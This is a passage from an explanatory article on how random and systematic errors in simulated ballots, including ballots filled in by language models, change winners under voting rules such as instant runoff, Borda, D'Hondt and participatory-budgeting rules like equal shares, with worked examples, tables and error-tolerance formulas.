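An instant runoff with many candidates is a series of contests to avoid last place, each with its own margin. B beats A by 18 points in the final count, but reaches that count only by beating C by a single vote. A close elimination doesn't change the result if the same candidate wins either way, but this one decides the winner because B's and C's supporters have different second choices.

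Suppose there are 1,000 voters in the same proportions, and each ballot has a 15% chance of being replaced by a random ranking. On average, B's lead over C in first choices shrinks from 10 votes to 8.5, with a standard deviation of about 13. About 26% of the time, instant runoff eliminates B first and elects A. Borda and pairwise comparison practically never elect the wrong candidate, because B's lead over A is much larger. With 10,000 voters, the risk under instant runoff falls to about 2%, but only if the errors are independent. If the model's bias moves just over half a percentage point of first choices from B to C, A wins however many voters the researcher simulates.

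### How often random errors change the winner

Heilman compared several voting rules in simulated elections where voters were equally likely to choose any ranking. Each ballot then had a fixed chance of being corrupted, meaning replaced by a random ranking. The table gives the share of elections in which the winner changed.

| Rule | 3 candidates, 1% corrupted | 3 candidates, 10% corrupted | 4 candidates, 1% corrupted | 4 candidates, 10% corrupted |
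|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% | 7.8% | 25.1% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 25.5% |
| Kemeny–Young | 7.1% | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Instant runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 29.5% |
| Ranked pairs | 9.6% | 24.3% | – | – |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 31.2% |

All of these rules are less stable than majority rule with two candidates. Three of the rules in the table are Condorcet-type. Copeland gives each candidate a point for each pairwise win and subtracts one for each loss. Kemeny–Young selects the overall ranking that least contradicts the voters' pairwise preferences. Ranked pairs accepts the pairwise results in order from most to least decisive, skipping any that would complete a cycle.

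Heilman suggests that rules with more conditions give random errors more opportunities to change the outcome. The results for instant runoff fit this explanation, since it does worse than plurality in every column. Copeland's high figure may be due more to ties. With three candidates and voters like these, about 8.8% of large elections have a cycle, and under Copeland a cycle is a three-way tie. If a random draw broke these ties separately in the original and the corrupted election, the winner would differ in almost 6% of elections even if no ballot changed.

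The smaller gaps between rules may not reflect differences in the rules themselves. With three candidates, Kemeny–Young and ranked pairs always pick the same winner unless there is a tie, but their figures at 1% corruption are 7.1% and 9.6%. Ties or details of the simulation must therefore account for this 2.5-point gap, which is about twice the gap between plurality and instant runoff.

### What mathematicians have proved

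For plurality with three candidates and a very large electorate, there is an exact formula, which appears within a larger expression in Heilman (2026), in *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT*. If ρ is 1 minus the corruption probability, then

P(outcome flip) = 2/3 − 3 × [arccos(−ρ)² − arccos(ρ/2)²] / (4π²).

This gives 6.7% at 1% corruption and 20.9% at 10%, close to the simulated figures. It extends the geometry of the two-option case. The three vote totals determine a point on a plane divided into three 120-degree sectors, one for each possible winner. Corrupted ballots move the point, and the outcome flips if it crosses into another sector. Heilman proved that the Borda count has the same geometry, so in the limit of many voters it is exactly as stable as plurality.

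The Plurality Is Stablest conjecture holds that no other rule can do better than plurality, as long as every candidate is equally likely to win and no voter has much influence. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Small Correlations* (Heilman and Tarter, 2020) proved it for three candidates when nearly all votes are corrupted. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (Heilman, 2023) extended the proof to corruption above 90%, and the August 2026 paper extended it to 60% or more. Other mathematicians had solved the case in which corruption shrinks toward zero, but the statement was still a conjecture at fixed rates such as 1% or 10%. Heilman and Tarter note that it is false if the candidates' chances are unequal.

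Heilman similarly conjectures that Borda is the most stable of the rules that never elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every other one head to head. Plurality can elect such a candidate. If 40 people vote A > B > C, 30 vote B > C > A and 30 vote C > B > A, A wins under plurality but loses to both B and C by 60 to 40. Heilman proved that the Borda conjecture holds at any corruption rate where the plurality conjecture does. The Borda conjecture is therefore true for three candidates when at least 60% of ballots are corrupted.

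### Smaller errors and more realistic voters

Like coin-tossing voters, voters who choose rankings at random produce unrealistically close results, so Heilman's percentages can't be used to forecast a real election. The percentages also cover only one kind of error, in which a wrong ballot is unrelated to the correct one.

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, studied smaller errors and got nearly the opposite order. They replaced each ballot v with a ballot v′ with probability

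P(v′) proportional to φ^d,

where d is the number of swaps between neighboring candidates needed to turn one ballot into the other, and φ is between 0 and 1. Small changes are therefore more likely than large ones. In elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters, Copeland and Borda kept their winners best, followed by Bucklin, which looks for the candidate whom a majority ranks highly. Then came instant runoff, and plurality was last.

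The voters can't be the whole explanation, because the rules also differed in elections with voters who chose rankings at random. In those elections, the original winner's chance of winning fell below half at an average of about 4.5 swaps per ballot under plurality and instant runoff, and about 9 under the other three rules.

The kind of error explains much of the difference. Suppose every ballot ranks ten candidates, and an error swaps two adjacent candidates at random on each one. The swap changes the favorite on one ballot in nine, and plurality counts each of these as a vote for a different candidate. Under Borda, a swap moves only one of the ballot's 45 points. In a large electorate of random voters, these swaps do as much harm under Borda as replacing 1.2% of the ballots with random rankings. Under plurality, the equivalent is 12.3%.

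The effect of errors also depends on the electorate. Boehmer and colleagues also simulated two opposing camps that rank ten candidates in opposite orders. Under instant runoff, the last two candidates are then usually the camps' favorites, and a ballot needs nine swaps to switch from one to the other. Under Copeland, a single swap on each of a few ballots can move the larger camp's second choice ahead of its first. Boehmer and colleagues do not consider instant runoff's stability an advantage here, since a small difference in the camps' sizes decides the election anyway.

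The winner's lead only roughly indicates how safe the result is. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) found that, in elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters, Borda winners who led by more than 50 points were very robust, but those who led by less than 10 points could be either robust or fragile.

### Errors concentrated on one rival

Even under plurality, the same number of wrong ballots can have different effects depending on which options receive them. Suppose 100 people choose among five sites for a library, with 40 votes for the park and 15 for each of the others. A simulation that gets only 16 of the park's voters wrong is 84% accurate and leaves the park with 24 votes. If the 16 wrong votes are spread evenly over the other four sites, each rises to 19 and the park still wins. If they all go to the station, the station wins with 31.

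*From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this for repeated calls to a language model, where the most frequent answer wins. Merging several wrong answers into one can never help the right answer win, because the merged answer has at least as many votes as any of the answers merged into it, while the right answer's total stays the same.

The number of alternatives that wrong answers are spread across can greatly change how often the right answer wins. In one example, each call gives the right answer with probability 0.3, a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and no answer with probability 0.1. In a vote of 16 calls, the right answer wins 7.4% of the time if there is only one wrong answer, and 88.7% of the time if the wrong answers are split evenly among 32 alternatives.

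Spreading errors does not always help, though. Li and Li call a rival pivotal if the right answer would win without the last call but lose if that call went to the rival. With r independent calls left, moving a small probability ε from wrong answer a to wrong answer b changes the right answer's chance of winning at the rate

r × [P(a is pivotal) − P(b is pivotal)].

In an election, moving errors from a candidate with no chance of winning to the runner-up therefore makes the outcome more likely to change, even if the errors become more evenly spread.

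Varying the order of the options helps order effects cancel and can also spread errors over more wrong answers. Li and Li tested this on a word-sorting task by shuffling the input separately for each call. With shuffling, the plurality answer of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, was correct 21.1 percentage points more often, while the accuracy of single calls hardly changed.

### Random errors that favored one candidate in Tasmania

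Random errors can also become one-sided if they make some ballots invalid more often than others. Blom, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral*, found this in Australian Senate elections, which use the single transferable vote, a version of instant runoff for several seats. Candidates win a seat when they reach a quota of votes, and their surplus votes move to those voters' next choices at reduced weight.

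Australian voters can rank parties above a line on the ballot or individual candidates below it. A single "1" is enough for a valid vote above the line, but below it each number from 1 to 6 has to appear exactly once. Blom and colleagues took the published ballots from 2016 and 2019 and randomly replaced some digits, as a faulty scanner might.

In Tasmania in 2016, Nick McKim of the Greens won the last of twelve seats, finishing 141 votes ahead of Kate McCulloch of One Nation. In simulations of the count, as the error rate rose from 0% to 1% per digit, McCulloch went from never winning the seat to winning it almost every time. Another test made digits that look alike more likely to be confused, with an average error rate of 0.89%, and McCulloch won 99.5% of its 1,000 simulations.

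The scanner errors didn't depend on whom people voted for, but the two candidates' supporters filled in their ballots differently. Of the ballots that ranked McCulloch or her party above McKim or his, 81% were above the line, compared with 70% of those that preferred McKim. Below-the-line ballots were much more likely to become invalid, so McKim lost more votes. When Blom and colleagues required only a valid first choice on both kinds of ballot, the errors mostly left the result unchanged.

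A second effect worked in the opposite direction. A wrong digit can cut a ranking short, which hurts candidates who depend on later choices. McCulloch depended on them more than McKim did, so this helped McKim, but not enough to save his seat.

Error rates of up to 1% changed who won a seat in only one of the study's 16 elections, Tasmania in 2016. Independent estimates of the real error rate ranged from 0.01% to 0.38% per digit, so such errors are a concern for close elections rather than for most Senate results.

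If a researcher discards simulated rankings with missing or repeated candidates, and the model makes these errors more often on long rankings, candidates whose supporters rank many names will lose more ballots. To check for this, the researcher needs to count the discarded ballots separately for each group of voters and compare the outcome with and without repaired ballots.

### How well language models fill in rankings

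In Yang and colleagues' Zurich experiment, ranked ballots agreed best with the results of the other formats when people voted, but agreed least when Llama 2 did. GPT-4 did best when it distributed points among the projects. Yang and colleagues suggest that points may suit simulated voters better than rankings. Both models are old, and voters were choosing a set of projects, as in Majumdar and colleagues' comparison of ballot formats, so the finding may not apply to a current model choosing a single winner.

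Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared real and simulated rankings more directly. They asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four chatbots and rank them, and had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. The simulation recovered the rough overall order of the chatbots. But its individual judgments fell far short of the accuracy that people's own consistency would allow, and it was more influenced by position than the participants were. A rough overall order may not be enough to pick a winner, since the participants' two favorite chatbots were close.

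*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested models that predicted people's choices between pairs of policy proposals, and counted how often a model chose the same proposal when the order of the two was reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon 7B generally did so more than 70% of the time. The other models were less consistent but similarly accurate.

Position bias is much smaller in some newer models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that it is pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, showed almost none.

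*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that order effects can be a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. If the model picks whichever option is listed first in both orders, averaging the two answers gives each option 50%. Across many models tested, this averaging made their other choices easier to predict. A Borda count or a pairwise comparison can record this tie by giving each option half a point. Instant runoff needs a strict order, so the researcher has to break the tie, preferably by a separate random draw for each voter.

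Pairwise questions can also produce answers that fit no ranked ballot. For the same voter, the model might put the park above the station, the station above the school and the school above the park. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a mix of several underlying rankings describes models' choices better than a single one.

The lower places on a ballot can be unstable even when the top looks good. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three small models lists of 25 films or books to rank for a user, shuffling each list 20 times. On average, two rankings of the same list disagreed on 15% to 21% of pairs. Random sampling did not cause this disagreement, because they read the rankings from the models' probabilities.

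A correction based on the position of the model's top pick did best at getting a relevant item into the top five, but two rankings of the same list under this method agreed only slightly more often than random rankings would. Checking only the first choices on simulated ballots could therefore miss errors that affect a Borda count or change the second choices that decide an instant runoff.

Two other methods made the whole ranking more stable. Combining three shuffled lists by Borda count reduced the disagreement to 10–14% of pairs. Asking for the favorite, removing it, shuffling the rest and asking again reduced it to 8–12%, but needed 25 calls per list. Neither method consistently improved the top picks.

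## Errors in elections for seats, committees and shared budgets

Many votes choose more than one winner, such as the members of a parliament or committee, or several projects that share a budget. A simulation of such a vote can be partly right, for example by naming nine of the ten committee members who actually won. It therefore matters how much of the result is wrong, as well as whether any of it is.

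### Parties near a threshold

In many proportional elections, a party gets seats only if its vote share reaches a threshold, typically 3% to 5% (Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues, 2025, *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds*). Suppose the threshold is 5% and a party's true share is 4.5%. If the model wrongly assigns 10% of the party's voters to other parties and 2% of all other voters to this party, the party loses 0.45 percentage points and gains 1.91 (2% of 95.5). Its simulated share is then about 6.0%, so it enters parliament in the simulation.

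The model is five times as likely to misassign one of the party's own voters as it is to wrongly give the party another voter, but there are 21 times as many other voters, so the party gains more votes than it loses. If a is the share of its own voters that a party loses and b is the share of all other voters that it gains, the simulation overstates every party whose real share is below b/(a + b), which is 16.7% in this example.

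Variance compression can instead leave a small party with almost no votes. In Kang's simulation of the 2017 South Korean presidential election, Yoo Seung-min got 0.5% of the vote, compared with an actual 6.8%, and Sim Sang-jeong got 0.02%, or one of 5,000 simulated votes, compared with an actual 6.2%. That election had only one winner, but errors like these in a parliamentary election would leave both candidates' parties without seats.

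A single model can also inflate one party's share and reduce another's to almost nothing. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of a sample of German voters, when just under 15% had voted for it, and the far-left Die Linke to under 2%. These are recommendations rather than predicted votes, so they are not ballot errors, but a simulated electorate with the same tilt would leave Die Linke far below a 5% threshold.

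A small error can change whether a party wins seats if its vote share is close to the electoral threshold. *Seat Allocation and Seat Bias under the Jefferson–D'Hondt Method* (2018) describes the Polish election of 2015, in which coalitions needed 8% of the vote and single parties needed 5%. The United Left coalition won no seats with 7.55%, while the Polish People's Party won seats with 5.13%. An error of half a percentage point could have given the coalition seats, and an error of 0.2 percentage points could have left the People's Party with none.

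### From votes to seats

A mistake about one small party also changes how many seats all the others get. One example is a parliament with 100 seats, a 5% threshold and the D'Hondt method, which divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on and gives the seats to the highest results. Party D is the 4.5% party from the example above, and the voters it loses split evenly among the other three parties.

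| Party | Real vote | Real seats | Simulated vote | Simulated seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48.5% | 51 | 47.7% | 48 |
| B | 29.0% | 30 | 28.6% | 28 |
| C | 18.0% | 19 | 17.8% | 18 |
| D | 4.5% | 0 | 6.0% | 6 |

The simulation gets 97.6% of the ballots right, and A's share is off by less than a percentage point, but A loses its majority. Most of the error in seats comes from the threshold. Without a threshold, the true result would be 4 seats for D and 49 for A, and the same ballot errors would move two seats instead of six.

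Delemazure and colleagues study systems in which voters can name a second choice in case their party misses the threshold. A simulation of such a system must also predict these second choices, though they matter mainly for supporters of parties below the threshold.

### Three ways to share a budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects a city should pay for with a fixed sum. Three rules are common in the research.

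- Greedy selection goes through the projects from most to least votes and funds each one that still fits in the budget.
- Equal shares gives every voter the same part of the budget, to spend only on projects they voted for. Supporters can fund a project if they have enough money left between them. They split the cost, and anyone who runs short pays whatever they have left.
- Phragmén's rule starts every voter with nothing and pays them all at the same steady rate. As soon as a project's supporters can afford it together, they buy it and their balances return to zero. The rule skips projects that no longer fit in the budget.

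Equal shares also needs an order in which to fund projects. If voter i has bᵢ left and values project c at uᵢ, the price per unit of value is the number q for which

Σ min(bᵢ, q × uᵢ) = cost of c, summed over the supporters of c.

The project with the lowest q comes first. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes two forms of the rule. In the approval form, every project is worth 1 to each supporter, so the project with the lowest cost per supporter comes first. In the cost form, a project is worth its cost, so an expensive project with many supporters can come before a cheap one with fewer.

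Suppose ten residents share a budget of £100,000, or £10,000 each. Residents 1 to 6 approve a playground for £60,000, residents 1 to 5 also approve a football pitch for £40,000, and residents 7 to 10 approve a garden for £30,000. The table shows the real result and three simulations, without the extra step that many cities use to spend leftover money.

| Ballots | Greedy | Equal shares, approval form | Equal shares, cost form | Phragmén |
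|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | playground, pitch | pitch, garden | playground, garden | pitch, garden |
| Resident 6 doesn't approve the playground | playground, pitch | pitch, garden | pitch, garden | pitch, garden |
| Resident 5 approves the garden instead of the pitch | playground, garden | pitch, garden | playground, garden | pitch, garden |
| Residents 5 to 9 approve the pitch, instead of 1 to 5 | playground, pitch | playground, garden | playground, garden | playground, garden |

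None of the four rules gives the right outcome in all three simulations. In the first, the playground's five remaining supporters have only £50,000, so they can't pay for it under the cost form. In the second, one wrong ballot puts the garden ahead of the pitch under greedy selection, and the pitch no longer fits within the budget.

The third simulation gets eight ballots wrong but has the right total for every project. Greedy selection uses only the totals, so its result doesn't change. The approval form and Phragmén's rule also depend on which projects share supporters, so they can give the wrong result even when every total is right.

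### The Aarau budget vote

Majumdar and colleagues compared all three rules on ballots that six language models filled in to simulate real people. In the 2023 budget vote in Aarau, 1,703 residents each divided 10 points among at least three of 33 projects, and the city used equal shares to spend 50,000 Swiss francs. The researchers had profiles for 505 of these voters. They also used an earlier survey in which 3,314 people chose among five made-up projects, and US election surveys from 2012, 2016 and 2020. The final version appeared in February 2026, but all six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, are now old.

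| Vote | Options | Average match between individual ballots |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau budget vote | 33 | 5.7% |

In the Aarau votes, the simulated results matched the real ones much better than the simulated ballots did. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, the simulated winners matched the real ones by 69.9% on average. Majumdar and colleagues report that this is 31.6% higher than under greedy selection. They don't say whether they mean percentage points, so the figure for greedy selection could be about 38% or about 53%.

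Equal shares tends to fund more projects than greedy selection, and funding more projects can by itself raise the match. So the researchers repeated the comparison with only the most popular equal-shares winners, limited to the number of projects that greedy selection funded. The match was still 22.8% higher than under greedy selection. This control may still favor equal shares, because it drops the least popular winners, which a simulation is probably most likely to get wrong.

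The language models did slightly worse than a conventional neural network that predicted ballots from the same kinds of personal traits. The network's match was 1.7% higher for individual ballots and 2.9% higher for outcomes. However, such a network must be trained on real ballots, which a city may not have before a vote.

The kinds of projects each person liked were the most useful information in the profiles. Leaving this out lowered the match by 18.1%, while leaving out political interests lowered it by only 3.5%.

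### What the matching score counts

These percentages come from pairwise matching, which compares two ballots one pair of projects at a time. If a voter ranks project i above project j, or approves i but not j, the ballot contains the preference "i over j"; ties don't count. The score is based on how many of the real ballot's preferences also appear in the simulated one. To compare outcomes, the researchers treat winners as approved and losers as not approved.

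For approval ballots with m projects, suppose the real voter approves h of them, the two ballots have o approved projects in common, and u projects have an approval on at least one of the ballots. As a share of the real preferences, the match is

o × (m − u) / (h × (m − h)).

If Ruth approves 5 of 33 projects and her simulated ballot also approves 5, including 2 of hers, then o is 2 and u is 8. The score is 2 × 25 / (5 × 28), or 36%. With two options, the score is 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one.

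The 84.5% for US elections and the 5.7% for Aarau cannot be compared directly, because random choices would score differently in the two settings. With two candidates, a coin toss scores 50%. With 33 projects, a simulated ballot that approves k at random scores on average k(33 − k) / (33 × 32), which is 3% for one project, 6% for two and 13% for five. With five projects, random ballots score 20% for one approval and 30% for two.

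By this calculation, the individual ballots in both Aarau votes may have been little better than random. That conclusion is uncertain, because the published figures average over several ballot formats and the paper gives no explicit formula for the score. But if it is right, the 70% match between outcomes is harder to explain.

### Why poor ballots could produce a good result

One possible explanation is that each ballot contained a little information, and the errors mostly canceled out in the totals. Another is that equal shares would have funded many of the same projects with almost any set of ballots.

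Under equal shares, a project that costs 2% of the budget needs only 2% of the voters to spend their whole share on it. In Aarau, 20 of the 33 projects cost less than 5,000 francs each, and together they cost 51,330 francs, almost exactly the budget. If every project had about the same number of supporters, as with random ballots, the approval form of equal shares would fund roughly the cheapest projects until the money ran out, while greedy selection would go through the projects in a random order. Equal shares could therefore match the real result much better than greedy selection even if the simulated ballots were random.

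The method of equal shares is also stable when no voters are simulated, and Majumdar and colleagues offer a similar explanation for this stability. They removed real voters at random and counted how many projects joined or left the list of winners.

| Voters removed | Average changes, equal shares | Average changes, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.6 |
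| 85% | 2.5 | 4.8 |

When 80% of the voters were removed, about 83% of the projects funded under equal shares were still funded. If a result hardly depends on who votes, a simulation can match it easily, so the match is weak evidence that the simulated voters resemble the real ones. Running the same rules on random ballots, or on real ballots from another city with similar projects, would show how much of the match comes from the projects' prices.

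### Changing the ballot format

The researchers also checked whether simulated voters chose consistently when the ballot format changed, for example from naming one project to distributing points. The language models' consistency ranged from 69% for DeepSeek R1 to 76% for Llama 3 8B. Llama picked from a small set of projects for every voter, so its higher consistency is not a sign of quality.

Human voters scored 97%, but the comparison favors them. In the actual Aarau vote, people filled in only the points ballot. The researchers derived the other formats from it, counting the project with the most points as the single choice and every project with any points as approved. The human ballots therefore agree almost by construction, while the models had to answer each format separately.

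Equal shares also reduced the effect of these inconsistencies. More than 80% of the result stayed the same between formats, which was 12.2% higher than under greedy selection. Cheap projects could explain this as well.

### Filling in for people who don't vote

Majumdar and colleagues then replaced only the voters most likely to abstain. They measured how much of the damage the simulated ballots repaired:

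recovery = (match with simulated ballots − match without them) / (1 − match without them).

If abstention lowers the match with the full result to 80%, and simulated ballots raise it to 90%, the recovery is 50%.

The simulated ballots helped more when they replaced likely abstainers than when they replaced random voters. Of 252 voters, 126 had little interest in politics or civic life. When GPT-3.5 voted on behalf of 94 of them under equal shares, the recovery was up to 50% higher than for a random group. It was about 40% higher for people with weak digital skills and 25% for people with low trust in institutions. Across these groups, the proportional rules recovered 7.5% more than greedy selection, or 6.7% more with the same number of winners.

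Simulated ballots for likely abstainers mostly restored projects that would otherwise have lost their funding, while those for random voters mostly removed projects that would otherwise have been wrongly funded. Simulating the more active voters worked no better than simulating random ones, so the models may be better at predicting some kinds of people than others.

In the survey with five projects, leaving out likely abstainers didn't change the equal-shares result, so adding simulated ballots for them could only have made it less accurate.

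### One approval can replace a whole committee

Mathematical work on voting rules is less favorable to proportional rules. Suppose a town elects a two-person committee from Ana, Amir, Bea and Ben. Four voters each approve a different pair: Ana and Bea, Ana and Ben, Amir and Bea, and Amir and Ben. A fifth voter, Ruth, approves nobody. Each candidate has two approvals, and the town breaks ties in the order Ana, Amir, Bea, Ben.

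One proportional rule fills the seats one at a time and counts a ballot as half a vote once it has elected someone. Ana wins the first seat on the tie-break. Bea and Ben each share a supporter with Ana, so they drop to 1.5 votes, and Amir wins the second seat with 2. If the model wrongly predicts that Ruth approves Bea, both winners change. Bea wins the first seat with 3 votes. Ana and Amir each share a supporter with Bea and drop to 1.5, so Ben wins the second seat.

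The example is a small case of a result that Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2022) prove in *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules*. The same thing can happen under Phragmén's rule and for committees of any size. Ordinary approval voting elects the candidates with the most approvals, so the error about Ruth would give Bea a seat but leave Ana in place. In *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026) show that adding, removing or moving one approval never replaces more than one member under this rule.

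With ranked ballots, too, the effect of a small error depends on the voting rule. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017), in *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules*, studied what happens when one voter swaps two neighboring candidates in their ranking. If the committee consists of the candidates with the highest Borda scores, the swap changes at most one member. Under the single transferable vote, it can change who is eliminated first, and the vote transfers that follow can replace the whole committee.

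These worst cases depend on ties or near-ties. Faliszewski and colleagues also tested random errors in the 2022 study, using simulated elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. They randomly added or removed approvals and measured how often the committee changed and how many members it lost. Approval voting, proportional approval voting and Phragmén's rule gave nearly the same results on both measures. One can therefore infer little about how often errors replace a whole committee from the fact that they can.

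### 460 real budget votes

Boehmer and colleagues tested budget rules on approval ballots from 460 real participatory budgeting votes. At a noise level of 10%, each of a voter's decisions to approve or not approve a project had a 10% chance of being redrawn at random, in a way that kept the expected number of approvals the same. They ran this test 100 times at each noise level up to 25% and looked for the lowest level at which the list of funded projects changed in most runs.

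The table shows how many of the 460 results usually changed at or below each noise level. "Greedy by cost" ranks projects by approvals per unit of cost rather than by approvals alone.

| Rule | 5% noise | 10% noise | 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17 | 34 | 77 |
| Greedy by cost | 41 | 67 | 128 |
| Phragmén | 47 | 86 | 151 |
| Equal shares, cost form | 75 | 121 | 187 |

Under every rule, most results held even at 25% noise. But at 5% noise, more than four times as many results usually changed under equal shares as under greedy selection, the opposite of what Majumdar and colleagues found in Aarau. Boehmer and colleagues explain that the greedy result changes only if projects swap places in the ranking by votes and the swap affects which projects fit in the budget. Under the proportional rules, one extra approval can also change who pays for a project, and therefore what those voters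 can afford later.

In one vote under equal shares, changing an average of 55 approvals, or 0.026% of the total, left a winning project with only a 49% chance of keeping its funding. Greedy selection can also be fragile. In a 2019 vote in Warsaw, a project with 268 approvals and a cost of 185,472 złoty was not funded, while cheaper projects with as few as 193 approvals were. Two changed approvals could move the 268-approval project ahead of one with 269. It would then use so much of the budget that a third project, whose own approvals hadn't changed, would usually lose its funding.

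The effect of noise also depends on how a city spends the money that equal shares leaves over. Boehmer and colleagues mainly used a method that raises every voter's share by 1% at a time until the chosen projects would exceed the budget, then spends what remains by greedy selection. With this method, 187 results usually changed by the time noise reached 25%, compared with 77 under greedy selection alone. The number was 114 with another method, which gives voters a small amount of value even for projects they didn't approve.

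### Any change or how much change

Boehmer and colleagues count a result as changed if even one project differs, while Majumdar and colleagues measure how much of the result stays the same.

Both findings could be true of the same votes. Suppose greedy selection funds 5 of 33 projects and equal shares funds 15. Errors replace one funded project in 30% of simulations under greedy selection and in 60% under equal shares. The equal-shares result changes twice as often, but it keeps 96% of its projects on average, compared with 94% under greedy selection. Both rules have a pairwise score of about 93%.

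In Boehmer and colleagues' data, how stable a rule appears, and how it ranks against others, depends heavily on the measure. On average, more than 95% of funded projects kept their funding under every rule and at every noise level, even though many results changed by at least one project. Equal shares without the final greedy step was the least stable of the five versions tested when measured by changed results, with 223 that usually changed by 25% noise, but the second most stable by the share of projects that kept their funding.

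Counting projects can also understate the error, because a city may fund 14 of the right 15 projects and still spend half of its budget on the wrong one. Except under greedy selection, the share of projects that kept their funding was generally higher than the share of money that went to the same projects, so the projects that lost out tended to be expensive.

But the measure probably doesn't explain the whole conflict. In the example above, it closes the gap between the rules but doesn't give equal shares a large lead. In Aarau, equal shares kept its large lead after the researchers equalized the number of winners. The 2022 committee experiments also suggest this. All candidates cost the same and every committee had ten members, and neither measure separated the proportional rules from approval voting.

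Majumdar and colleagues' test with randomly removed voters is a more direct check, because it includes separate averages for the runs in which the winners changed. It is weak evidence, however, because the table contains an error. With 10% of voters removed, the average for runs with a change is lower than the average for all runs, which is impossible. With half of the voters removed, the figures imply that the result changed in about 79% of runs under equal shares and in all runs under greedy selection, which would make equal shares more stable in Aarau on both measures.

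Aarau's many cheap projects are a likely reason for the difference, and the version of equal shares used may be another. Boehmer and colleagues tested the cost version, which tends to fund expensive projects early, and found expensive projects less secure than cheap ones under this rule.

The kinds of error also differ. Boehmer and colleagues changed approvals independently, and *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2020) shows that many rules can find the right committee given enough ballots with reasonable random noise. Language models make errors that are shared across simulated voters, and extra ballots don't remove them. If a model overstates every simulated voter's liking for transport projects by the same amount, it can change the results for several projects at once under any of these rules.

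To separate these explanations, a study would need to count the same simulated ballots from many cities under every rule. It would also need to report how often the result changes, how many projects are wrongly selected, and how much money goes to them.

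## How much error can be tolerated

An error tolerance is the largest error at which a simulated vote still produces the right outcome, either with certainty or with a chosen probability. It depends on what the researcher knows about the errors. If researchers know only how many ballots are wrong, they have to allow for the possibility that every error hurts the winner. They can accept many more errors if they know that most of them cancel out.

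### Tolerances for a two-option vote

Each ballot that moves from the leader to the rival cuts the lead by two votes. If the real margin is m and a fraction e of the ballots is wrong, the leader still wins, whichever ballots they are, as long as

e < m/2.

A model that gets 85% of ballots right guarantees the right winner only if the margin is above 30 points, as in a 66 to 34 vote. In a 52 to 48 vote, it would need to get more than 98% right. Likewise, if the simulated margin is more than twice the fraction of wrong ballots, the real winner must be the same as the simulated one. This second test is useful because the researcher can see the simulated margin before anyone votes.

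If the researcher knows the share error, the earlier condition for one-sided errors applies, and the simulation gives the right winner as long as it understates the leader's share by less than m/2. In the 2020 election data, Qi and colleagues found that Claude got about 15% of ballots wrong, but its share error was only 3.1 points. The rule based on ballot errors therefore guarantees the right winner for margins above 30 points, and the rule based on share error lowers that threshold to 6.2 points.

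A researcher can measure the share error only against real votes, usually from an earlier election. Llama's share error in 2020 was 1.4 points, too small to change the winner if the margin was above 2.8 points. But in the 2012 data its share error was 8.3 points, so the margin would have had to be above 16.6 points to rule out a wrong winner.

A researcher who doesn't know the error in advance may still know how large it typically is. Suppose the error in the margin follows a normal curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. Then

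P(outcome flip) = Φ(−m/σ).

The flip risk is at most 5% when the typical error σ is no more than the margin m divided by 1.645. In a 4-point race, that limit is 2.4 points. For a 1% risk, the divisor is 2.33 and the limit falls to 1.7 points. The simulated Senate races of 2026 had a typical error of 8.3 points, which meets the 5% limit only for margins above about 14 points. In a 4-point race, an error that large would put the wrong candidate ahead almost a third of the time.

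| Real margin | Accuracy that guarantees the winner | Share error that guarantees the winner | Typical error in the margin for a 5% flip risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | over 99.5% | under 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 4 points | over 98% | under 2 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 points | over 95% | under 5 points | 6.1 points |
| 30 points | over 85% | under 15 points | 18.2 points |

The requirement in the last column is the easiest to meet, but it assumes that the errors are centred on zero. Even polls of real people can fail this condition. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) reports that polls understated the Democrat's margin in 26 of 27 races for governor and the US Senate, by as much as 8.9 points. On average the polls were 4.2 points too Republican, and they varied around that average by about 3 points, so the typical error was 5.1 points.

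With a 4.2-point lean toward Republicans and 3 points of variation, the polls would put the wrong candidate ahead in about 53% of the races that a Democrat wins by 4 points, and in 0.3% of those that a Republican wins by 4. Treating those 5.1 points as centred on zero would give a 22% risk in both cases. To keep the risk at 5%, a Democrat would need a lead of about 9 points and a Republican less than 1, so each party needs its own tolerance.

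The formula also takes the real margin as its input. A researcher can substitute a simulated lead of, say, 4 points only if close and lopsided results were about equally likely beforehand. If close results were more likely, part of the simulated lead is probably error, and the risk is higher than the formula gives.

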